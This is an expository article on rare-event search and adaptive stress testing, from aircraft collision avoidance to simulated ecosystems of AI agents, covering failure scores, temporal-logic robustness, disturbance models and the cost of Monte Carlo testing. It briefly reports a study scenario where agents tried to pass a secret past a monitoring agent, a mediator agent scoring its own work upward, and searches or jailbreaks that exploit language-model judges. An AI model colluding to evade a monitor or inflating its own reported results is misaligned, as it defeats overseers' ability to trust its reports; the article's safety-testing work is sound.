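# Adaptive stress testing and rare-event search: finding unlikely failures in simulation, from aircraft encounters to AI agent ecosystems

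## What a failure search needs, and why random simulation is not enough

Rare-event search methods use computer simulation to find failures so unlikely that ordinary testing would almost never show them. Engineers developed these methods for systems in which even a very rare failure matters, such as aircraft collision avoidance, automated driving and power grids. One of them, adaptive stress testing (AST), searches for the most likely failure of a simulated system. It chooses the circumstances that lead to that failure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) set out the method and applied it to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. Other methods look for any failure, or estimate how often failures will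 happen.

The same problem arises in agent ecosystems, where many AI agents, often from different developers, affect one another through messages, markets, shared tools or shared data. Most of the demonstrated results concern one aircraft or one car, and it is still largely unknown how much of the technique will work for hundreds of interacting agents.

### The parts of the problem

An aircraft collision avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, advises the pilot to climb or descend at a set rate. In their simulations, Lee and colleagues assumed that pilots take five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three to respond to any later one, and then comply perfectly. This is usually soon enough. But in one simulated encounter between two aircraft that both carried the system, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system advised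 one pilot to climb but before the pilot had begun to, so the climb started from below the other aircraft. The system then reversed its advice, but the pilot's delay used up the remaining time, and the aircraft almost hit each other 36 seconds into the encounter. The simulated sensors were free of noise and no equipment broke, so ordinary manoeuvres with bad timing were enough to cause the near-collision.

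This example contains all the parts of a failure search. The *simulator* is the program that computes what happens, here second by second. The *system under test* is the system whose failures we want to find. Here it is the collision avoidance software; in an agent ecosystem it may be the whole population. The *environment* is everything else in the simulator, including the pilots, the sensors, and the motion of the aircraft. A *disturbance* is anything uncertain that the search may set during a run. Lee and colleagues let their search control how the pilots flew whenever no advisory was in force. Other disturbances suit other concerns. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk on a similar two-aircraft problem, uses observation errors, and a series of them misleads the controller into a collision.

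A *disturbance model* is the probability distribution over possible disturbances in a given situation. For the aircraft, it came from a statistical model of how pilots fly, which researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from the US national airspace. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and disturbances in one simulated run. The *failure event* is the precisely defined set of outcomes that count as failure. For aircraft, the usual choice is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

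That definition involves two aircraft, so testers cannot check it by examining one piece of software. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the general point with the rule that a test vehicle shall not hit pedestrians. The rule concerns the pedestrians as much as the car, so testers have to examine the two together. The survey also distinguishes white-box methods, which use knowledge of a system's internals, from black-box methods, which need only the ability to run the system and observe its output. Lee and colleagues had to use black-box methods because they received ACAS X as compiled code with a hidden internal state. Someone testing an ecosystem of agents from several companies will often have to do the same.

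A single disturbance rarely makes a mature system fail, so the search has to cover sequences of disturbances. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, as described in a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab. If a pilot had only ten options each second, a 50-second encounter would allow 10^50 sequences for that pilot alone.

### Three tasks on one simulator

Write x for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, p(x) for its probability under the disturbance model, and f(x) for the trajectory that results. Corso and colleagues define three tasks in these terms:

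- Falsification: find any x for which f(x) ends in failure.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all x for which f(x) ends in failure, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: add up p(x) over every x for which f(x) ends in failure. (Where disturbances vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.)

Falsification is the least demanding, because it doesn't use p(x). A single counterexample proves that the system can fail, and early in development that may be all an engineer wants. But an adversary can almost always force a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, so the designer learns very little from finding it.

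Most-likely-failure analysis deals with this by ranking failures according to how plausible the disturbances are, so an engineer can start with the ones that real traffic is most likely to produce. But the ranking does not measure how often the system will fail. A system might have one fairly likely route to failure, or millions of unlikely routes whose combined probability is higher, and the most likely single trajectory looks much the same in both cases.

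A regulator deciding whether to approve a system generally needs the third quantity, because many systems have risks that nobody can eliminate, and the regulator must judge whether the risk is low enough. But an engineer can't tell from a probability alone what to repair. The second and third tasks also depend on an accurate disturbance model. If the model understates how often pilots turn sharply, the ranking and the estimate will both be wrong, and more computing will not help.

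### What proof can and cannot reach

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe. Formal verification can prove this by describing the system as a mathematical model and then either deriving the safety property by logic or checking every state the model can reach. A successful proof covers every disturbance the model allows, including those nobody would have thought to simulate. However, formal verification is difficult to apply to large systems. Lee and colleagues observe that people who try often simplify the model or verify only part of it, and that when an automated theorem prover fails to find a proof, its user does not know whether the property is false or merely hard to prove.

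An annual competition gives a fair idea of what verification can currently do for neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on benchmarks that include 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, for issuing turn advisories to aircraft. The original attempts to verify their properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some did not finish; the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks. The benchmarks also include much larger networks, such as an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so verification is no longer limited to toy networks. But for the classifier, the tools must prove only that limited changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change the label. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, uses networks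 cut down to two or three layers.

Most of these properties also concern a single pass through a network. A proof that an advisory network never recommends a sharp left turn in a certain region of states does not show that two aircraft will miss each other over the next 50 seconds. Some benchmarks, with two to six state variables, include the motion of the controlled system. For these, a proof must hold over a whole bounded space of states.

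The gap is wider for AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on agents built on large language models and found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. One tool in the survey checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only if the developer fixes the workflow in advance, and most deployed agents make up their plans as they go. Adding agents makes verification harder than adding steps does. If each of 200 agents could be in just two states, the population would have 2^200, or about 10^60, joint states. Checking a standard class of properties takes polynomial time for one agent but is PSPACE-complete for several running together, and no efficient general algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems. Checking each agent separately avoids this difficulty but misses cascades, which are failures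 that spread because each affected part makes others more likely to fail.

Proof and search can still work together. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer et al., MIT Press, 2026) covers both, and a team might verify a small safety-critical component and search for failures in the larger system around it. Usually the team can test the larger system only by running it, so it has to choose which runs to do.

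### What plain random simulation costs

The obvious approach, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw disturbances at random from the disturbance model, run the simulator many times, and count the failures. It is unbiased, easy to run in parallel, and requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of computation it needs.

Let p be the true probability of failure per run. Each of N independent runs is then like the toss of a very lopsided coin, and the estimate is the fraction of runs that fail. The variance of that fraction is p(1−p)/N, so its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

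relative error = √((1−p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

The product Np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on how many failures occur, and successful runs add almost nothing to it. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and 1% requires about 10,000. If p = 10^-5, getting 100 failures takes about ten million runs.

The same calculation appears in other work on rare failures. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) derives it for a simulated network, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) states the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of 10^-r with a 10% error takes 10^(r+2) samples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studies how often users get a language model to break its safety rules, gives ten million samples for a probability of 10^-5 and calls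 that infeasible for conversations of several turns. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives roughly 10^11 model runs for an event with a probability of 10^-9.

With too few runs the estimate misleads in a particular way. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) takes a structure that fails with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^-5 and repeats the Monte Carlo estimate 30 times at each of several budgets. At the small budgets, most of the estimates are exactly zero. The formula shows why. Ten thousand runs would produce 0.15 failures on average, so about 86% of such batches contain none, and their authors would report a failure probability of zero. A batch that happens to contain one failure gives 10^-4, nearly seven times too high. No batch of that size can give an answer close to the truth. (A clean batch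 does place an upper bound on p, though a loose one.)

Comparing two versions of a system takes far more runs than roughly estimating the failure rate of one. Lee and colleagues reproduce official comparisons between the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X and TCAS, the older system it was to replace. In one set of about six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.18 × 10^-4 per encounter with TCAS and 1.74 × 10^-4 with ACAS X. Another comparison used 75 million encounters. If the six million were equally weighted random draws, they would yield around a thousand near collisions for each system and a relative error of about 3%, which is enough to establish a 20% improvement. With only a hundred near collisions per system, from separate samples, the improvement would be hard to tell from chance. Failures with a probability of 10^-5 are about twenty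 times rarer than these, so comparing systems on them would take even more runs.

### An invented example: 200 purchasing agents

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, 200 AI purchasing agents buy goods for their owners over 50 rounds. In every round, each agent's price-lookup tool fails with probability 0.01. A tool failure can leave an agent with a false price record, and agents can copy false records from one another. The failure event is that at least 100 agents act on the same false record in one run. Its assumed probability is 10^-5 per run, which is not derived from the other numbers.

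Suppose the real ecosystem goes through 1,000 such runs a day. The failure will then happen about once every 100 days, often enough to matter to the people whose money the agents spend. Yet a developer who simulates 10,000 runs before launch has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Finding even one failure takes 100,000 simulated runs on average, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes ten million, or 27 years of operation. Because failures are so rare, nearly every run lasts the full 50 rounds, so ten million runs with 200 agents require about 100 billion agent decisions. If each decision needs a call to a language model, few organisations could pay for that once, let alone after every change to an agent.

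Tool failures are common, averaging 100 per run, but the right agents rarely lose their tools at the right moments for one false record to reach half the population. Checking every possible arrangement of failures would take too long. There are 19,900 pairs of agents, about 1.3 million triples and about 2.5 billion sets of five. At one second per simulated run, a single machine would need under six hours for the pairs, 15 days for the triples and 80 years for the sets of five, even without varying when the failures occur. If each agent in a triple can lose its tool in any one of the 50 rounds, every triple becomes 125,000 cases, and the 15 days become about 5,200 years.

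The example also shows how much the second and third tasks can differ. Here, a disturbance sequence is one possible pattern of tool failures over the 10,000 agent-rounds. The most likely pattern has no tool failures, and its probability is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^-44. Each additional tool failure makes a pattern 99 times less likely. A search for the most likely failure will therefore favour a cascade that starts from very few tool failures, perhaps three, although almost every real run contains dozens. This result is useful to an engineer because three tool failures are much easier to understand than a hundred. But it does not indicate the overall failure probability of 10^-5, which is the sum of the probabilities of at least 10^38 patterns, each negligibly likely.

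## Turning a systemic failure into something a computer can search for

Nearly all simulated runs end harmlessly, so a search can improve on random simulation only if it gets some information from those runs. The failure event gives only a yes or no for each run, so the tester also needs a failure score, a number that measures how close a completed run came to the event. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies AST to software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. Its simulator reports both whether the event occurred and a miss distance. If a run ends without the event, the search receives the negative of the miss distance as its reward, so closer misses get higher rewards.

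If the tester left out the score and rewarded only failures, the search would do no better than random simulation until it happened on its first failure, because nothing in the reward would favor one disturbance over another. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, studied this problem with a simulated car and a pedestrian crossing the road, leaving the distance between the two out of the reward. They also point out that a search rewarded for each likely disturbance, in order to find likely failures, may learn to choose only ordinary disturbances and never reach a failure. Without the score, the search needs a very good method of exploration. Go-Explore, which returns to promising earlier states and explores onward from them, found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

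### From a rule to a number

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold. The tester joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds "always", "eventually" or "until", usually with a time window. Corso and colleagues use it to write the rule against near mid-air collisions, with h and v for the horizontal and vertical separation in feet:

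always not (h < 500 and v < 100)

The same formula also gives a failure score, called its robustness. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the standard way to compute it. A statement such as h ≥ 500 has the score h − 500. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive result means the run satisfied the formula, and a negative result means the run violated it.

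Two aircraft are safe at a given moment if h is at least 500 or v is at least 100, so the score for that moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100. Here are four seconds of an invented encounter:

| Second | h | v | h − 500 | v − 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2,100 | 230 | 1,600 | 130 | 1,600 |
| 36 | 1,230 | 185 | 730 | 85 | 730 |
| 37 | 400 | 140 | −100 | 40 | 40 |
| 38 | 650 | 95 | 150 | −5 | 150 |

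The aircraft broke each limit once but never both together. The robustness is the smallest score, 40 feet, which comes from second 37.

This number depends on the units. If the tester divides each margin by its own threshold, second 37 scores 0.4 and second 38 scores 0.3, so the worst moment changes. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness, and that rescaling them requires ranges the tester may not know. The minimum also depends on a single instant, so a disturbance that brings the aircraft closer together at any other second may leave the score unchanged. This makes the search harder for the optimisers that falsification tools use.

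### A rule for 200 purchasing agents

The failure event in the purchasing example was that at least 100 agents act on the same false record in one run. A computer can't check this yet, because it doesn't specify whether they must all do so in the same round. Assume that they must, and let n be the number of agents acting on the most widespread false record in a given round. *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (2016) provides the pattern: an inner formula determines which agents are behaving in a certain way, and an outer formula sets limits on how many do. The simplest rule is "always n < 100", and its robustness is 100 minus the highest count in the run. (A robustness of exactly zero counts as failure here.)

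But a high peak is not the only thing that can go wrong. Thirty agents that keep buying at a false price for the rest of the run may cost their owners more than 110 that correct themselves a round later. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define resilience as recovering from a violation within a set time and then staying recovered for another set time. For the purchasing agents, the rule might be that once 20 or more act on a false record, the count must drop below 20 within five rounds and stay there for ten:

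always, in rounds 1 to 50: n < 100 and (n < 20 or, starting within 5 rounds, n < 20 for 10 rounds)

The simulator has to run to round 64 to check the rule for round 50. Chen and colleagues' own formula is slightly stricter because it counts only the first recovery. If the agents recover briefly and then relapse, they fail, even if they make a lasting recovery before the deadline.

The standard scoring rules can give a quiet run the same robustness as one that came much closer to a cascade. In a quiet run where three agents act on a false record in every round, the first half of the rule scores 97 and the second half 17, so the robustness, the lower of the two, is 17. If the count instead jumps to 60 for two rounds and then returns to three, the first half scores 40 and the second half still scores 17. The robustness is again 17, so a search could not distinguish the two runs. Dividing each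 half's score by its own threshold fixes this, giving 0.85 for the quiet run and 0.40 for the other.

Rescaling won't help if cascades are all-or-nothing. If false records either stop at about five agents or sweep through 150, most harmless runs will have almost the same score, however close they came to tipping over. The tester then needs an earlier sign of trouble, such as how many agents hold a false record that they have not yet acted on. (Methods that copy promising runs partway through need a separate progress score for unfinished runs.)

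### What to measure in an ecosystem

Distance is an obvious measure for two aircraft, but an agent ecosystem has no equivalent. The number of affected agents is easy to count, but it treats an agent that overpays by a cent the same as one that empties its owner's account. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) breaks expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how far the harm reaches. Counting agents measures only the blast radius. A search can also push the count to 100 by making 100 price-lookup tools fail at once, which doesn't show how errors spread. One remedy is to count only affected agents whose own tools were working.

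Correlation between agents' actions is a useful measure because a tester can often detect it before any harm occurs. But agents that respond correctly to the same true price are also highly correlated, so a search could maximise this measure by announcing a genuine price cut to everyone. Agreement is even harder to measure from text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may express the same idea in different words, and so look more diverse than they are, and that similar wording can hide different reasoning.

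Correlated choices do harm when agents crowd into the same bad option. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

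The third measure is lost output or welfare, and travel time is an example. Of the four measures, this one is the closest to what people care about, but a total or an average hides who bears the loss. In Ezaki and colleagues' groups of 15 agents and five people, the overall average travel time works out at 71 minutes, but the agents averaged 80 and the people 44. A search can also find trivial ways to destroy welfare, such as closing both roads. The tester can guard against this by comparing the outcome with the best the agents could have achieved under the same disturbances.

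Recovery time doesn't measure how severe a failure was, so 20 agents stuck for 30 rounds look worse than 99 agents stuck for four. A search can also prolong the recovery indefinitely by renewing the disturbance every round, so recovery time should be measured from the end of the last disturbance. Failures near the end of a run can have misleadingly short recovery times, because Chen and colleagues' definition counts only the time left in the run when a violation outlasts it. They therefore restrict the method to runs long enough to fully evaluate every formula. They also keep the speed and durability of recovery as a pair of numbers, since neither is always more important. Most search algorithms need a single number, so the tester has to decide how to weigh the two against each other.

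### When good agents make a bad system

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, defined failures for 15 scenarios. For each scenario, they fixed the environment's rules and a risk indicator in advance, then repeated the simulation while varying conditions such as incentives or who could see which messages. In one scenario, five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round. If their requests exceed 20 in total, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/total)². Five requests of 4 are met in full, while five requests of 8 leave each agent with only 2. The agents asked for too much under all three sets of prompts, including one that made staying within capacity their primary goal. Asking for too much counts as a failure only if some allocation within capacity would have done the job, which excludes cases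 that no agents could have handled.

The multiplier measures damage well, but it would make a poor failure score because it equals 1 in every round that stays within capacity. Spare capacity, which is 20 minus the total, would distinguish a near miss at a total of 19 from a safe round at 10. Another scenario tested whether two agents could pass a secret number past a third agent that was monitoring them. They failed in all ten runs. The indicator was only whether the receiver got the number right, so it doesn't show which attempt came closest.

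In two other scenarios, the system behaved in ways that tests of its parts would not have predicted. GPT-4o, when tested alone, asked for clarification of ambiguous travel and trading requests. When Huang and colleagues placed it in a pipeline of several agents, the pipeline went ahead without asking in all twelve runs, three for each of four variants. In a medical pipeline, one agent correctly applied the clinical guidelines, but a later agent playing a senior clinician recommended the wrong treatment. The final plan was wrong in all ten runs when the prompts mentioned the clinician's experience and right in all ten when they did not.

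These contrasts are too large to put down to chance, but some others are not. Three simulated sellers drifted into high prices in one of five runs under one prompt, none of five under another and three of five under a third, a difference that could easily be luck with so few runs. The failures were common enough to appear in a handful of runs, so the study shows how to define failures of a system of agents but not how to find rare ones.

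Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at a market, where the true value of an asset provides a standard to measure against. They split each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and the non-corrective part is everything else. If the non-corrective parts are independent, they tend to cancel out in a large population. If they are correlated, some of the error remains:

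variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's non-corrective part, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as the population grows, but the second doesn't. The researchers estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With those values, going from 10 agents to 200 reduces the variance only from 0.0111 to 0.0101. If the agents were independent, it would fall from 0.0021 to 0.0001.

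To measure the correlation, they gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared all 21 pairs. Pairs with higher average scores on general benchmarks had more strongly correlated non-corrective behaviour. The average score explained roughly half of the variation between pairs, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the relationship is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

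The researchers then simulated a 100-round market in which the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced traders that placed random orders with language-model agents, testing one model at a time. The larger the share of language-model agents, the more closely the price tracked the true value. Correlated behaviour therefore accompanied better prices, so a search that treated correlation as failure would have flagged markets that were working well.

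With only language-model agents trading, the average distance between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ranked by market accuracy, the models are in the reverse of their order on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Flash Lite had the lowest benchmark score but produced the most accurate market because it traded most aggressively against mispricing. Three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, so the result does not establish a general rule. Still, it shows that agents with better individual scores can produce a worse system, so a search for systemic failures should use a score for the whole system.

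The market behaved very differently when every agent received the same misinformation. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With only language-model agents trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under neutral commentary, but only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders did so under the misinformation. The pricing error is a suitable failure score here because it captures both the benefit and the danger of agreement. The disturbance to search over is the shared information.

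*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a game where agents compete for a limited resource. In the condition with the most overload, agents that followed a group won 84.2% of the time, while the system was overloaded 91.5% of the time.

### Language models as judges

A program can compute a price error from the simulator's records, but it can't as easily judge whether an advertisement misrepresents a product, so testers often give such questions to another language model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5 to rate, from 1 to 10, how far advertising copy had drifted from a technical report after three agents had handled it in turn. In another scenario, the agent that summarised a negotiation also scored how close the parties were to agreement. The scores rose sharply when the researchers told this agent to mediate as well. Since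 the mediator was scoring its own work, the researchers would need an independent score to confirm that the agreement was real.

Even a fairly accurate judge is a poor detector of rare events. Suppose a failure has a probability of 10^-5 per run and a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. Among 100,000 random runs, there will be about one real failure and 1,000 false alarms. Averaging several ratings of each run reduces random noise but not a bias that all the ratings share.

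A search makes this worse because it looks for high ratings, whether or not they are correct. If it can choose the messages that agents receive, it may find wording that makes the judge report collusion while prices stay the same. The same problem affects research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that a new attack may have a higher success rate only because it is better at exploiting the judge.

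It is safest to define the failure event using the simulator's records, such as prices and payments, and use the judge only to guide the search. If the event depends on the meaning of a text, people should read every failure the search reports, which is feasible because there will usually be few. Reid and colleagues recommend checking the judge against human ratings of a representative sample, and again whenever the task, the connections between agents, or any of the models changes. The sample should include runs that the judge rated harmless. If the judge consistently misses one kind of failure, the search will steer away from it, and nobody will see the runs that would reveal the mistake.

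## Modelling which disturbances are plausible

A search guided only by a failure score finds absurd failures as readily as plausible ones. It may even favour absurd ones, such as an oncoming car swerving across at the last moment, because extreme manoeuvres close the distance fastest. A disturbance model estimates how likely each disturbance is, so the search can weigh the swerve against more probable failures.

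Lee and colleagues assume that, given the state of the simulation, the disturbances at different moments are independent. The likelihood of a trajectory is then a product:

p(x) = p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

Here x_t is the disturbance at step t, and s_t is the state in which it occurs. Suppose that an oncoming driver swerves in a given second with probability 10^-7, and that the car ahead brakes hard with probability 10^-3. A collision that needs one swerve has a likelihood of about 10^-7. One that needs two hard brakings has a likelihood of about 10^-6, so it ranks higher. (AST uses the logarithms of these factors as part of its reward.)

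The probability this formula gives depends heavily on what the state records. Suppose a price tool is down 1% of the time. If rounds were independent, ten failures in a row would have a probability of 10^-20. But outages last, and if a tool that is down stays down for the next round with probability 0.9, the same ten failures have a probability of 0.01 × 0.9^9, or about 0.004. The formula gives this second answer only if the state records whether the tool is already down.

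The state was also incomplete in the aircraft study, whose simulator left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive. In some of the near-collisions, a pilot suddenly accelerated vertically towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicts, because in reality the alerts make them less likely.

### Where the probabilities come from

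Lee and colleagues had an unusually large amount of data on encounters between two aircraft. The Lincoln Laboratory model is based on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, and it represents how climb rates and turn rates change during an encounter.

For three aircraft, Lee and colleagues used a simpler set-up, the Star model. It places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, and draws their airspeeds, altitudes and vertical rates uniformly from preset ranges. Uniform ranges need no data, but they make extreme values as likely as ordinary ones and exclude anything outside the range. High turn rates contributed to failures with two aircraft but to none with three, a difference they attribute to the Star model.

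Experts can estimate probabilities where nobody has collected data, but few can tell whether an event has a probability of 10^-4 or 10^-5. If an estimate is ten times too low and the disturbance occurs three times in a trajectory, the trajectory's estimated likelihood is a thousand times too low.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of radar data is the deployment log. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, studied outages and recovery in services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such records are easy to convert into probabilities. For example, a service that is down for ten hours in 90 days is unavailable 0.46% of the time. But the rates can change quickly. Ookla, a network analysis company, counted the days on which user complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times their usual level. Across four major apps, it found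 six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026 (ICTbusiness, *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, 2026).

Some disturbances appear in no log, such as an odd but believable message from a customer. A tester can ask a language model to rate how realistic they are. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes using such ratings in automated driving to filter out unrealistic scenarios. Wu (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, proposes testing whether a model's judgement stays stable when the scenario changes slightly. Even a stable rating is not a probability. A score of 8 out of 10 could correspond to a probability of 10^-2 or 10^-5, so multiplying scores along a trajectory does not measure how likely the trajectory is. It is safer to discard disturbances rated below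 a cut-off, or to calibrate the ratings on disturbances with known frequencies.

### What can go wrong among agents

Many more kinds of disturbance can occur in an agent ecosystem than in an aircraft encounter, and only some of them have measurable probabilities.

| Disturbance | Example | Where a probability could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | An agent happens to choose a different supplier | The language model's own output probabilities, or repeated sampling |
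| Inputs | A seller lists a wrong price | Records of past inputs, if future ones will resemble them |
| Tool faults | A price lookup times out | Logs of tool calls |
| Message faults | A message arrives late or incomplete | Delivery logs, though these can miss changes in content |
| Agents joining or leaving | An agent crashes, or a new one enters the market | Logs for crashes, mostly guesswork for new agents |
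| Hostile agents | A seller plants a false price | No stable source |

Token sampling is randomness inside the system under test. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) allows for such disturbances, as well as those that affect observations or the environment. A language model computes an exact probability for every token, although a commercial provider may not reveal it. But the probability of an exact message is rarely useful. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 200-token message has a probability of about 10^-60, yet many other wordings would place the same order. The tester needs the probability that the agent places the order, in any wording, and can estimate it by running the agent many times from the same situation.

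Fault-injection tools deliberately cause faults in tools and messages at chosen points in a running system. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present one in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* that can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool time out, or simulate a rate limit on a language model. They tried it on ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together. Delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average, but the median was only 6.6 seconds. A few runs therefore account for most of the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

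Most of these tools leave the frequency of faults to the user. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) terminates agents at random with a given probability. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) sets the probability that each document a search agent retrieves is trustworthy, relevant or factually correct, and tests values of 0%, 50% and 100%. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a fault rate of up to 0.5 per tool step. Even at a rate of 0.1, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault. These settings work well for comparing how agents handle faults, but they are not estimates of how often faults occur in practice.

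Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, came closer to a model based on measurement. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, and used a language model to classify the failures. Of the 13,824 reports they used, 91% described faults that persist until someone fixes them, and under 1% described faults that occur once and clear. The researchers note that these percentages describe the mix of reported faults, not how often tools fail, and that persistent faults are more likely to be reported.

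*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a very different mix, made up of transient faults: 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and smaller shares of other types. These percentages also apply only once a fault has occurred, so a tester still needs an overall fault rate. That rate affects the ranking. If it drops from 0.01 to 0.001, a failure that needs three faults becomes a hundred times less likely relative to one that needs only one.

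The faults that a tool injects may also differ from the intended fault model. One-off and intermittent faults made up nearly 9% of Iannillo and colleagues' fault profile but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that their software injected. Permanent faults recurred on every later call, which raised their share, and the software triggered intermittent faults less often than the reports implied. A tester can detect such a mismatch by comparing the log of injected faults with the intended probabilities.

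Message faults are harder to measure. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied them in more than 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems. They found that one kind of network fault can produce several kinds of message fault, or none, so the rate of lost packets does not give the rate of lost messages. Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. The share rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing. A model fitted to error logs would therefore underestimate how often the faults that agents are least likely to notice occur.

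### Faults with a common cause

Multiplying the probabilities of individual faults gives their joint probability only if the faults are independent. Suppose a cascade starts when three particular price tools are out in the same round, and each is out with probability 0.01. If the outages are independent, the probability of all three is 0.01³, or 10^-6. But if all three tools depend on one cloud provider, which fails with probability 0.001 and takes them all down, the probability is about 10^-3, a thousand times higher.

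The tester would not find the mistake by checking each tool's failure rate. If each tool also fails for its own reasons with a probability of about 0.009, its total failure probability is still 0.01. The correlation between any two tools' outages is only about 0.1. To find the shared provider, the tester has to count how often the tools fail together.

The remedy is to model the provider's failure as a separate disturbance that disables every tool depending on it. If all 200 purchasing agents rely on the provider, the independent model assigns a probability of 10^-400 to losing every tool at once, so a search for likely failures would never reach it. Including the provider's failure raises that probability to 10^-3. Fault-injection schedules can also miss such events. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* deliberately avoids giving all tasks the same fault pattern, which is reasonable in a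 benchmark but unsuitable for studying shared outages.

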